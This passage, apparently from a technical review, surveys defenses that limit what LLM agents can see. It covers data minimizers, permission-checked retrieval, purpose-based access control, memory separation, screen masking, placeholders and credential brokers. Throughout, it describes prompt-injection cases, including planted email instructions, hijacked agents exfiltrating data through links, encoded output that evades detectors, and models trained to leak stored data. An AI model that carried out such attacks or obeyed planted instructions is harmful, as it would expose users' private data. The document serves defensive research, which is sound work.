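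A designer could have the agent question the user before it selects any data. If the user says "sort out my flu shot", the agent could ask whom it will be dealing with. An answer such as "a pharmacist" would narrow the choice of data without involving an outsider. But the user may not know in advance what the pharmacist will need.

### When the user's data contains strangers' text

AirGapAgent's guarantee requires that neither the task nor the user's data contain the attacker's words. That is reasonable for a profile of 26 fields that the user filled in herself, but not for a mailbox, because strangers write much of it. A minimizer that reads the whole mailbox also reads any instructions planted there. An attacker could write, for example, that every password-reset message is essential to the task. EchoLeak used such material, a stranger's email among the user's own files.

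Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption for a related design in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, and say that documents with planted instructions would require additional defenses. AirGapAgent's results therefore apply to an outsider who asks for data in conversation, and are not evidence that a minimizer can safely sort through untrusted documents.

With structured data, the minimizer's first prompt contains only field names, so text hidden in a value can't affect which fields it approves. That text can still influence the second step, where a model reads the values to copy out the approved ones. A simple fix is to have ordinary code do the copying. Planted text could then no longer influence the selection, although it could still reach the second model if the code released the value containing it. This is harder with email, which lacks such informative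 labels. The sender and date reveal little about the contents, and a stranger can plant text in the subject line.

### Longer conversations and untidy data

Bagdasarian and colleagues allowed the outsider one question, arguing that this is the hardest setting for an attacker. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that they tested the design on unchanging synthetic profiles and gave no formal limit for many rounds. The reasoning behind the cap still applies to a long conversation, since the outsider can't extract a field that the second model never received, but each further question is another chance to extract what that model did receive. A company that handles many of the user's tasks could also combine the subsets released for each.

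Abdelnabi and colleagues, including Bagdasarian, ran the closest replication, using GPT-5 and *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark of more than 800 multi-turn attacks in conversations between a user's assistant and a company's agent. In their adaptation of AirGapAgent, a model checked whether each item of the user's data was relevant to planning a trip, then released it in full or blocked it. Attempts to extract private data still succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 88.5% for GPT-5 with no defense, though the first figure covers only two user profiles and the second covers four. The filter probably helped, but much less than in the 2024 experiment.

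Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the failure to the filter's all-or-nothing choice between releasing a piece of data whole and withholding it. A travel agent needs to know roughly where the user lives, so a relevance filter releases her full address when "the Paris area" would be enough. Attacks on data that was relevant and useful to the trip succeeded most often, at 76.2%. That can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on data unrelated to the trip also succeeded 64.6% of the time, and a good relevance filter should have blocked that data. The task description was broad, covering activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance, and may have led the filter to release too much. Another possible cause is that the same documents contain both needed and private facts, which Abdelnabi and colleagues describe as normal for people's data.

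Their own system reduced the rate to 5.5% on the same attacks. It makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it, and converts the outsider's messages into a fixed set of form fields, which leaves no room for a persuasive story. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because it tests two defenses against one and because the researchers had derived the system's rules from conversations with the same two profiles, including some of the attacks. With only the first defense, reducing the detail in the data, the rate across all four profiles was 29.3%. That is a fairer comparison with 67.3%, and it still suggests that a minimizer should choose how much detail to release as well as which fields. The component that reduces the detail never sees the outsider's messages, so it keeps the separation that made AirGapAgent work.

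Screens pose a similar problem because they mix what a task needs with whatever else is open. *Minim* (2026) applies task-based selection to them. Suppose a user wants help replying to an email while a notification on her screen shows a verification code. A program on her computer scores every element of the screen for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, then sends the remote agent a reduced view without the code. This is meant to keep unnecessary data from the agent, whether or not anyone has hijacked it.

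### Asking the user without wearing her out

When a minimizer releases less data, the agent has to go back to the user more often. Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, warn of "privacy fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop paying attention to them. If the user then approves every request, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can get the data the minimizer withheld.

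Flemings and colleagues try to reduce the interruptions by reusing the user's earlier decisions. Their system describes each request by the type of data, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, and the purpose or conditions. It then looks for past requests that differ in at most one of these respects and ranks the two differing values. If the user once let a bank have her full social security number to open an account, the system infers that the bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. If she refused to give a hospital part of the number, it refuses the full number too. When her past decisions don't provide an answer, it asks her.

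The test used 60 survey answers from each of about 800 people to predict ten of their other answers. The method's error in identifying requests that the person would approve was up to 40.6% lower than that of a model simply shown the past answers. The score left out requests that the system would have passed to the user, which are likely to be the harder ones.

Flemings and colleagues also assume that nobody designs a request to manipulate the agent. A hijacker could describe his request to resemble one the user has already approved, for example by claiming the same purpose, and the system would then release the data without asking her. To prevent this, the runtime would have to take the recipient and the purpose from the user's task, never from the outsider's message.

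## How can search, memory and browsing be limited to what a task needs?

A minimizer such as AirGapAgent's can choose the data an agent needs from a short profile before a conversation starts. Most office agents can't work that way, because they search as they go and nobody knows at the start which documents later steps will need. The operator can still have ordinary software check each data request as the agent makes it, and these checks work even when an attacker controls the model.

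### Checking permissions before the search

Agents usually search documents by similarity. Software converts the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The search does not check who is allowed to read a passage. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested a store that held very similar material from different organizations. Without an access check, 52% of queries leaked another organization's text.

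Many systems search first and then filter out the passages a user may not read. Those passages have already left the store by then, so a bug in the filter can let them through to the model. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such bugs and found leaks on 2 of 1,000 queries. Late filtering also loses permitted results. If a user may read only a few of 50,000 passages, the search will probably return only forbidden ones, and the filter will remove them all. In *Securing the Agent*, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in a store of 50,000. A database that applies the access rule during the search avoids both problems.

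*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defenses for document search, cites a test in which late filtering exposed forbidden text on 86.1% of queries. That is far above 2 in 1,000, probably because the test counted everything the search step returned, not just what passed the filter.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safer order of steps for an organization's document assistant. Software first looks up the identifiers of documents that might answer the request. A gate then checks each document's labels against the requester. The store fetches the approved documents, and no document text enters the model's context before then. The gate never reads the request, so no wording can widen what it releases. This helps against injection, because a hijacked agent will ask for whatever the attacker wants in whatever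 words work best.

Leaving the check to the model is much less reliable. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) measured how well models follow access rules when they write the database query themselves. In a small trial where each role could read only certain rows, DeepSeek-Coder broke the rules at a rate of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke them at a rate of 2.8% and was too strict at a rate of 9.9%. The models made these mistakes without an attacker trying to cause them.

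### When the user may read almost everything

A permission check stops an agent from reading what its user may not read. It does little when the user may read almost everything, such as a support employee whose login opens every customer's file. The EchoLeak attack didn't have to bypass an employee's permissions, because Copilot had the same access as the employee. Only 16 of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues surveyed treated a user with legitimate access as the threat.

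Thornton and colleagues tighten the check by requiring a doctor to be assigned to the patient a document concerns, as well as to have a role that may read it. They tested the gate on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, or 2,520 possible pairings of a person with a document. By their counts, the role rules alone would allow 626 pairings, and the assignment rule blocks 367 of those, leaving 259.

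That is a large cut, but the assistant can still see everything its user is allowed to see. While it books an appointment for one patient, it can open the files of all the doctor's patients, and so can anyone who hijacks it. Thornton and colleagues assume that everybody acts in good faith and aim only to prevent accidental disclosure.

Their gate also depends on correct labels, which they tried having language models write, using seven configurations of six models. The models put 78% to 86% of documents in the right sensitivity category, but the worst configuration got the list of permitted roles right for only 23%. When the models labeled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. On 214 information flows from court cases under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the best configuration was right 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures the law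 forbids. Thornton and colleagues conclude that accountable people should write the policy, which is a lot of work for an organization with millions of unlabeled files.

### Asking what the data is for

Database researchers worked on limiting access by purpose long before anyone built agents. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that a database should store personal data together with the purposes for which an organization collected it, and run only queries that fit those purposes. Its ten principles, drawn from privacy rules such as the US Privacy Act of 1974, include collecting the minimum, limiting use and disclosure, and deleting data once it has served its purpose.

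Agrawal and colleagues at IBM illustrated the design with an online bookseller. One table lists, for each purpose and field, who outside the company may receive the data and how long the company keeps it. A second table lists which programs may read it. To complete a purchase, the shipping program can read only the customer's name, address, email and books, while the billing program can read only her name and card details. The bookseller keeps purchase data for a month, but keeps book history for ten years if it uses it for recommendations. The paper outlined this system but did not test it. An agent that used a single login to answer questions about both shipping and billing would undo the separation between the two.

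Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, gave the idea an exact rule. They arrange purposes in a tree, so that "marketing" covers several narrower kinds of marketing. Each data item carries a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. The database grants a request with purpose $a$ only if

$$a \in \mathrm{Allowed}^{\downarrow} \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin \mathrm{Prohibited}^{\updownarrow}$$

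The down arrow adds every purpose narrower than an allowed one. The double arrow adds every purpose narrower or broader than a prohibited one. Suppose a customer allows all uses except marketing by third parties. A request for "administration" succeeds, but a request for "marketing" fails because it would include third-party marketing.

The database also needs the true purpose of each request. Byun and colleagues have users state the purpose, and the system checks whether the user's role permits it, sometimes with conditions such as the time of day. This works poorly for an agent, because a hijacked model can submit a false purpose and a support role permits many purposes. The runtime could instead take the purpose from the ticket's queue or the current step of a fixed workflow.

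Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, test a related defense that hides risky tools from an agent until the runtime has trusted evidence of authorization, such as a recipient the user has confirmed. In their tests, this eliminated the targeted injected calls to high-risk tools. The defense collapsed when an injection could forge the evidence, so it depends on evidence from a source that injected text can't change. It also treats tools that only search or read as low-risk and requires no authorization for them, so it limits what an agent can do but not what data it can see.

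Rules that limit data access by purpose can work at scale. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of agent privacy, describes data warehouses that generate a restricted view of the data for each declared purpose. It argues that agents that write their own queries should have to work within such controls.

### Three fields out of forty

Suppose a furniture retailer stores 40 fields of data on each of its 200,000 customers, including contact details, date of birth, payment data, past purchases and staff notes. A customer asks the retailer's support agent when her sofa will arrive. The agent needs three fields: the order's status, the delivery date and the carrier.

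*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on whose data the agent may open, which business area it may query and which fields it may read, all of them outside the model and before the query runs. For this customer, the steps could go as follows:

1. She signs in, and the runtime takes her customer number from the login. The model can't change it.
2. She picks "Where is my order?" from a menu, and the runtime records the purpose as a delivery inquiry.
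3. A policy table, written by the retailer's staff, lists the three fields that a delivery inquiry needs.
4. The runtime obtains a credential that can read those three fields of her record for ten minutes and do nothing else.
5. The database returns three values, and the runtime adds them to the context.

| What the agent's credential opens | Values a hijacked agent could read |
|---|---|
| Every customer's record | 8,000,000 |
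| This customer's whole record | 40 |
| Three fields of this customer's record | 3 |

Tying the agent to one customer removes the most data and requires only an ordinary login. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same restriction for a furniture retailer's chatbot. Selecting only the fields a task needs removes far fewer values, but the values it removes include the date of birth and payment data, which are worth more to a thief than a delivery date.

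Field selection also removes one way for an attacker to insert instructions into the agent's context. The staff notes are free text, and an employee may have pasted part of a stranger's email into them. An order status doesn't carry this risk if its value comes from a fixed list.

The menu may not list a customer's problem, such as a sofa that arrived broken. But if she could type the purpose freely, a model would have to interpret her message, and malicious text in it could influence the result. With the menu, the worst she can do is pick the wrong purpose and expose a few other fields of her own record.

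As with AirGapAgent, the selected fields can still reveal information in the fields left out. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns of this risk. For example, if the order status names an adjustable hospital bed, the agent learns something about the customer's health.

Selecting fields is harder without a policy table. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) treats the selection as a search for the smallest part of a structured profile that meets the request. Mailboxes and shared folders rarely have that structure, so an operator usually has to limit access by folder, sender or date.

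### What builds up during a session

A credential can expire after ten minutes, but the values the agent has read with it stay in the context. If the agent reads three fields to answer a customer's first question, then three more for each follow-up question about a refund, a warranty and a change of address, it ends up holding twelve. An injection in the last message can target all of them.

The runtime can limit what stays in the context window by dropping each tool's output after use and keeping only the result, such as "delivery on Tuesday". The runtime can then reuse less of its earlier computation, and the agent may have to fetch the same data again. Letting ordinary code choose what to keep is safer than letting a model choose.

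A more thorough method gives each piece of work to a sub-agent, a separate run of the model with its own empty context. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this for an agent that must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate, isolated model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its own misclassification, but it can't reach the other files because the model reading it never sees them. The final step is riskier because it brings all the chosen files together. If ordinary code attaches them to the email, no model has to read them together.

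Giving a sub-agent an empty context protects little if the main agent then passes it the whole conversation, or if the sub-agent returns an entire document. The sub-agent also needs its own narrow credential, or it can fetch whatever the main agent withheld.

Sometimes the next task depends on the last one. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, and then asks for a summary of the same issue. The two tasks need different permissions. The runtime could securely erase the context and work out the permissions again, but the agent would lose what it had learned. The paper leaves open how to change an agent's permissions safely while a stranger's text is still in its context.

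### Memory that outlasts the task

Many agents also save facts to a long-term memory and look them up in later sessions. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that what an agent stores for one user can surface for another, and that an attacker can plant text that the agent retrieves weeks later. An attacker can also tamper with the model itself. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained models to read a user's stored details and send them out in requests that looked like ordinary searches.

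The largest test of separated memory concerns a different threat, an agent that repeats one person's secret to someone else. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, labels each fact with the people who were present when the agent learned it. If $V$ is the set of people in the current conversation and $A$ is the audience on a fact's label, the fact may enter the context only if

$$V \subseteq A$$

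An agent that learns something in a group chat with Alice and Bob is allowed to recall it in a private chat with Bob, but not what Alice told it privately. If the agent merges two facts into one summary, only people entitled to both facts may see it. When the software can't identify someone in the conversation, it lets only public facts into the agent's context.

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 computer-generated histories. None of the 200,000 contexts that the system assembled contained a forbidden fact. With an ordinary memory search that ignored the audience, 82% of contexts contained at least one. The design ensures that no forbidden facts appear as long as the software identifies people correctly. Less predictably, the restricted search also found more of the facts it was allowed to use. Its recall among the top five results was 0.30 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, because other people's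 facts no longer took up places in the results.

The rule does not protect against injection when the owner is alone with the agent, because the owner is allowed to see every fact. If the agent then reads a stranger's email, instructions in it can target the agent's whole memory. An operator could count the email's author as a person present, which would fit the version of least privilege that David C relays. The agent could then use only facts the stranger was entitled to know, which would often be too few to write a useful reply. Liu did not test this.

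Separating memory by task would protect against injection more directly. An agent booking a restaurant would have no access to what it learned while preparing a tax return. Liu objects that keeping a separate memory for each user or session makes the agent lose facts it could properly use. Separating memory by task would have the same drawback. A small profile shared across tasks, with entries such as the user's language and diet, would restore some of the convenience, and an attacker who reached it would gain little.

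Expiry limits how much a memory can accumulate, but deleting a fact thoroughly is difficult. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that fully meets the need to delete or revoke what an agent has stored. One reason is that copies survive in summaries. Liu's system refuses to use a summary once any of its sources has been revoked, though it doesn't guarantee physical erasure. Deleted entries can also stay in a search index. Liu, Wang and colleagues (Liu and colleagues above) describe a study in which an attacker with access to the index could partly reconstruct the deleted text until the operator rebuilt the index.

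### Which parts of a page a browser agent can read

An agent that works in the user's own browser can read whatever her logged-in accounts display. The simplest limit is a separate browser profile, signed in only to the accounts the task needs. An injection can't get a bank balance out of a browser that isn't signed in to the bank, provided the agent can't find the password elsewhere.

An agent usually gets access to all of a site or none of it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that hides parts of a page before the agent sees it. A configuration file links elements of the page to the data they display, and the user grants permission for some of that data, such as permission to read her June 2026 calendar. The software hides any linked element that her permissions don't cover and checks again whenever the page changes. The same permissions apply if the agent reaches the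 calendar through an API.

Sharma and Grossman assume that an attacker may control the agent, so their system suits the injection threat better than Thornton and colleagues' gate. But its default is weaker, because elements that match no entry in the file stay visible, whereas the gate refuses anything no rule permits. A site that adds a new panel could therefore expose data until someone updates the file. Visible elements can also reveal hidden data. For example, an event marked "weekly" reveals something about the following week. Sharma and Grossman tested the system on a game and a flight booking, but these demonstrations don't establish how much it would reduce theft in a real attack.

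They also offer a mode in which a language model works out which permissions are missing and grants them without asking the user. They call this mode insecure because an injection could manipulate the model.

Other designs control the browser's network traffic. *ceLLMate* (Christodorescu and colleagues) applies its rules to the requests a browser sends to a website, because rules about clicks and keystrokes are of little use unless one knows what those actions do. Rules on requests can let an agent open one GitLab issue but not the rest of the account. They are less suited to hiding one paragraph on a page the agent is allowed to open.

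### Removing the attacker's text

All these methods take private data out of the agent's reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similarly named pattern, context minimization, that removes untrusted text instead. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give her a large discount. The model first turns her message into a database query for current offers. The runtime then deletes the message, including the instruction, from the context, and the model writes the quote from the query and the results.

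The furniture retailer's agent shows why a system may need both methods. Suppose the customer has unknowingly copied a malicious prompt from a website into her message. If the retailer only minimizes data, the agent holds just three fields, but the prompt is still in the context and can make the agent put those fields in a link to the attacker's server. Deleting the message instead keeps the prompt from shaping the reply, but it leaves all 40 fields in the context, where instructions in the staff notes could make the agent leak any of them.

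Deleting the message after the model writes its query and narrowing the credential still leave the attacker one opening, because the model reads the message while writing the query. It could copy the malicious instruction into the query, where the instruction would survive the deletion. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore have the runtime sanitize the query before the model sees it again. A fixed template that accepts only an order number would do this, and the narrow credential limits what any query can return.

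Deleting the message can also remove information the reply needs. If the customer wrote that she is moving out on Friday and needs the sofa before then, the model that writes the reply won't have that deadline. Some tasks can't be done without the untrusted text. An assistant that summarizes a stranger's email has to read the email, though it needs almost none of the user's other data. An assistant that answers the stranger from the user's own files needs the email and some private data together.

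## Can sensitive values be hidden while the agent still does its work?

An agent often has to handle a value that it doesn't need to see. An assistant filing an expense claim must put the supplier's account number in the right box of a form, but it could do that with a placeholder such as [ACCOUNT_1]. Withholding the number altogether, as the furniture retailer withholds a date of birth, would leave the box empty.

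Placeholders let an agent use sensitive values without seeing them. Software on the user's side finds the sensitive values in a text, replaces each one with a placeholder such as [ACCOUNT_1], and records the pair in a table that the model can't read. The model plans with the placeholders. When it writes a tool call containing [ACCOUNT_1], the runtime looks up the real number and inserts it just before running the tool, a step called restoration.

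Most designers of such systems want to keep data from the company that runs the model, and few have tested them against injected instructions.

### Finding the sensitive values

The model still reads any value the detector misses. The simplest detectors are regular expressions, patterns that match strings of a given shape, such as ten digits laid out like a phone number. Names have no fixed shape, so many tools add named-entity recognition, in which a small model marks the names of people, places and organizations in text. Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, uses both.

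*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs for keeping personal details from the model provider and out of company logs. It tested them on 100 invented resumes containing 900 such details. All four designs also removed the applicant's name, which the software knew in advance.

| Design | Details caught | Median time per resume | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
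| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | under 1 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms | 5.0 s |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms | 1.4 s |
| Name recognition without Presidio, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms | 1.7 s |

The patterns missed the name of the one reference on each resume, 100 details in all. Their speed hardly justifies these misses, because the language model call that follows took a median of about nine seconds.

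The perfect scores come from easy text. The resumes averaged 523 characters, shared one layout, and used ten first names, ten surnames and five references. Yashwant and colleagues expect every design to miss some details in real documents. They also had to add a list of exceptions because the name recognizer labeled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) tested detectors on harder material, using 300 documents from AI4Privacy, a public collection of text with labeled personal data, and 493 records of agents at work from PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark. The table gives the share of identifiers still readable after redaction.

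| Detector | AI4Privacy documents | PrivacyLens agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 67.4% | 11.8% |
| Presidio | 52.2% | 8.9% |
| Patterns plus name recognition | 46.7% | 1.4% |
| Language model (8 billion parameters) rewriting the text | 22.1% | 60.3% |
| Small classifier trained on labeled examples | 7.4% | 1.8% |

Pattern matching combined with name recognition caught every identifier in the resumes but missed almost half of those in the AI4Privacy documents. The trained classifier missed far fewer, but it had been trained on other documents from the same collection, and it also removed 20% to 25% of the harmless text. When Ma and colleagues trained it on clinical notes instead, it missed 75.4% of the identifiers in general text. Operators therefore have to test a detector on their own documents, because published scores are a poor guide to how it will perform on them.

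A newer option is to mask sensitive text with a small local model. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model with 1.5 billion parameters that labels eight kinds of sensitive text, including names, account numbers and passwords (OpenAI, 2026). It is small enough to run on a laptop, which OpenAI notes lets users mask text before it leaves the machine. OpenAI warns in the model card that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, new credential formats and secrets split by other characters, and describes it as an aid to data minimization, not a guarantee of anonymity.

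A detector also has to check everything that enters the context, not just what the user types. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that used a routine command to list the programs running on a computer. One program had an API key in its launch command, so the key appeared in the output and then in the conversation sent to the provider. The key was inside shell syntax, where a scanner looking for "api_key=" would have missed it.

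Disguised values are even harder to detect. When Ma and colleagues put invisible characters into identifiers, a simple rule-based detector missed 99.7% of those it had caught before. The trained classifier withstood this change but missed 28.2% of numbers when they were spelled out in words. An attacker rarely gets to write the user's private data, but an agent hijacked through prompt injection could use a command line to print a file in an encoded form that the detector doesn't recognize.

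### What to put in place of a value

The crudest method replaces every sensitive value with the same word, such as [REDACTED]. The model then can't tell whether two redacted names belong to one person or two. Numbered placeholders with a type preserve that information imperfectly. In Yashwant and colleagues' scheme, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes [PERSON_1] and a later "Andre" becomes [PERSON_2], which could lead a model to treat them as different people.

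Agents that work with files and commands need more than the type. Suppose an agent on Alice's computer comes across this file:

`/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`

The path reveals the user, her company and a planned layoff. If the software replaces it with [PATH], the agent no longer knows whether the file is a PDF, which it must open with a PDF reader, or a Python script, which it can run. Xia and Park's system, SlotGuard, would give the model this instead:

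`[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`

The result still looks like a path, so the model can use it in a command and choose the right tool for a PDF.

Replacing a credential with a placeholder such as API_KEY may lead the model to conclude that the key is missing or to write a command with invalid syntax. SlotGuard instead substitutes a random string that preserves features of the real key's format, such as its length, prefix and permitted characters, so a database address that contains a password still looks valid.

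SlotGuard also has to use the same stand-in each time a value appears. For paths, names and other identifying details, it computes an identifier from the value:

$$u_s(v) = \mathrm{HMAC}_{k_s}(\tau(v) \parallel v)$$

Here $v$ is the real value, $\tau(v)$ is its type, $\parallel$ joins the two, and $k_s$ is a secret key that the software creates for each session. HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can compute without the key. A file keeps its identifier throughout a session and gets a new one in the next, so the provider can't use these identifiers to link sessions.

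Xia and Park compared the replacements on 200 tasks with four models. The typed placeholders gave a category and a code but did not preserve the original value's form.

| Model | Original text | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
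| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction broke restoration as well as reasoning. If every file appears as [PATH], the runtime cannot determine which one the model means. In a second test, models had to pick the right file in 160 exercises adapted from a simulated company. Generic redaction scored zero, typed placeholders scored 26.9% to 36.9%, and SlotGuard scored 87.5% to 95.0%. In a test of only 12 tasks, success fell from 83.3% to 50% when Xia and Park turned off either the realistic path endings or the realistic credentials.

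SlotGuard also hid more credentials than typed placeholders did. Of 852 planted credentials, typed placeholders left 23.5% recoverable, because those credentials appeared in separate pieces that a reader could put back together. SlotGuard links such pieces and left none recoverable. However, it found all the planted values in invented transcripts, and Xia and Park have not tried it on a working company's logs. They also did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct the hidden values from the remaining text.

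Preserving form leaks some private information, since anyone who reads the altered path learns that the user keeps a sensitive PDF in a folder called "legal". Xia and Park accept this because they designed SlotGuard to protect against a model provider that does its job honestly but may keep what it receives. They didn't design it to protect against an attacker who injects prompts, and they state that it can't stop exfiltration by prompt injection.

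### When to restore the value

A runtime can restore real values while the agent is still planning, or wait until an approved tool needs them. The timing matters because an agent copies text as it works, so an account number restored during planning can end up in a search query, a memory file and a log.

Ma and colleagues compared early and late restoration on 200 PrivacyLens tasks. Early restoration left 51.0% of the protected values readable in the text released to the agent, compared with 1.6% for late restoration. They acknowledge that this result follows almost directly from the design, because the software that releases the text also decides when to restore the values.

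The agent's own output is better evidence. With no protection, its last action contained 13.7% of the identifiers, compared with 4.8% under early restoration and 2.7% under late restoration, all measured before any final restoration. The agent ran on an open model with 32 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model from another family showed a similar gap between early and late restoration.

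Restoring the hidden values late does not seem to make the agent less useful. Ma and colleagues write that late restoration lowers helpfulness by 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but in their table it scores higher than early restoration, 2.26 against 2.15. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. With no protection, the agent scored 2.42.

Late restoration also limits what a prompt injection can expose. It keeps most real values out of the context, so an attacker whose message arrives halfway through a task can reach mostly stand-ins. With early restoration, the same attacker could reach about half of the real values.

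Attackers can target the table that links placeholders to values. In a test of their reference design, Ma and colleagues found that an attacker who had only the placeholders recovered nothing, while one who stole a session's access credential recovered every value from that session. An attacker who obtained the master secret could read the values from all sessions. The table must also stay outside the folders and databases that the agent's tools can open, or a hijacked agent could read it.

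### What the remaining text reveals

Text can still identify a person after their name is removed. A message about "[PERSON_1], the hospital's only heart surgeon, who resigned in March" identifies the surgeon to anyone who knows the hospital.

Ma and colleagues showed a human reader 102 pairs of a text and a sensitive fact, and asked whether the reader could still infer the fact from the text. The reader didn't know which method had produced each text. Without protection, the reader could infer the fact every time. With protection, the rate ranged from 52.9% for Presidio to 23.5% for a rule-based detector that also deleted a great deal of harmless text. These rates are rough because each method had only 17 items. A second reader independently judged all the items and mostly agreed.

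Two automatic measures had instead suggested that redaction barely helped. One counted how many of a fact's words survived, and the other asked a language model whether a reader could infer the fact. The language model agreed with the human reader about as often as it would have by chance, so any privacy study that relies on such a judge alone warrants caution.

An attacker who tries to infer redacted values can recover more of them than someone who only reads the text. Ma and colleagues gave a model the redacted text and a known fact with one value missing, such as a name or an amount, then had it choose the missing value from four options. When their trained classifier had removed the value from the text, the model still chose correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Attacker models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters did about equally well. Real attackers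 seldom have a shortlist of four, so their success rate would probably be lower than 64% in most attacks.

Plausible false values protect better than placeholders against a strong attacker. When false values replaced the placeholders in the redacted text, the 70-billion-parameter attacker chose correctly only 48.5% of the time. But the false values also misled the agent, and its helpfulness score fell from 2.42 to 1.69.

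All this surrounding text is still valuable to an attacker who injects instructions. If the agent emails him a redacted personnel file, the redaction may hide the employee's name but still disclose the diagnosis, dates and department. Placeholders therefore lower $V$ in the cap on expected loss by less than one would expect from the number of identifiers they hide.

### Hiding parts of a screen

Some agents read screenshots, which contain faces, photographs and thumbnails as well as text. A phone agent asked to send a beach photo to Bob doesn't need to see the user's other photos or recent chats.

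*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that covers sensitive material before a screenshot leaves the phone. A small local model first turns the request into a list of what the agent needs, such as a beach photo from the gallery. The software then splits each screenshot into text, icons and images and decides which to reveal. It shows everything on a settings page, but in a gallery it reveals only the pictures that match the request. It replaces each name with the same placeholder in the screenshot and the request, so the agent can still find [PERSON_1] in the contact list.

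In 28 tasks with planted private facts, Shen and colleagues scored leakage from 0 to 1, giving more weight to facts about matters such as health and money. They counted only facts that the task didn't need, and only runs in which the agent finished the task. Leakage was 0.766 with unaltered screenshots and still 0.752 when only the sensitive text was replaced, because the pictures and layout revealed most of the same facts. With the full system, leakage fell to 0.268 and the agent completed 25 of the 28 tasks, about as many as without protection.

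The system needed to know the agent's task to hide sensitive values without blocking the work. When Shen and colleagues removed that information, leakage fell to 0.028, but the agent finished only 9 tasks. The full system was much less effective in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, where it reduced leakage to only 0.347, compared with 0.402 for text replacement. A language model judged what each set of screenshots revealed. Shen and colleagues checked a sample of its judgments by hand and found them consistent with the screenshots, which partly addresses concerns about such judges.

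On AndroidWorld, a general test of 116 phone tasks, the system lowered success from 66.4% to 55.2%. The agent often took a different route through an app when parts of the screen had changed, and sometimes ran out of steps.

CAPED's rules rely on knowing the app, and general-purpose models do poorly without such help. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on finding private regions in 4,080 screenshots, using regions marked by people as the reference. On average, the models found 52.9% of the private items on Android and 13.5% on desktop computers, where screens are more crowded. An item counted as found only if the model read the text and located it accurately, so a mask based on the model's answer might still have covered part of an item scored as missed.

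Masks also make it harder for an agent to click in the right place. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit the right spot in 96.5% of the original Android screenshots and 70.6% of those with black boxes over private regions. Accuracy was 72.7% when the text was replaced instead of covered. These masks hid private items whether or not the task needed them, so a selective system like CAPED should lose less accuracy.

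Both groups were concerned with what a remote model learns, and Shen and colleagues explicitly exclude prompt injection. A hijacked agent could, for instance, tap a covered photo. CAPED can intercept the tap and ask the user whether to reveal the photo, but this protects her only if she notices that her request didn't require the photo.

### Keeping passwords and keys out of reach

Passwords and API keys are the easiest values to hide because a model never needs to reason about them. It only needs the service to accept its request. A credential broker is a program that holds the keys and adds the right one to each request after the agent sends it.

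Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, documents a broker of this kind for agents. The agent works inside a sandbox, where it sees only a dummy value such as "proxy-managed", and the real key stays on the host computer. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host checks whether the destination is on a declared list of services and, if it is, adds the key to the request.

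Having a broker add the key to outgoing requests is safer than detecting and replacing keys in the text, because the key never enters the text and no detector has to find it. It also limits where the key can go. If a hijacked agent sends a request to the attacker's server, the broker does not add the key.

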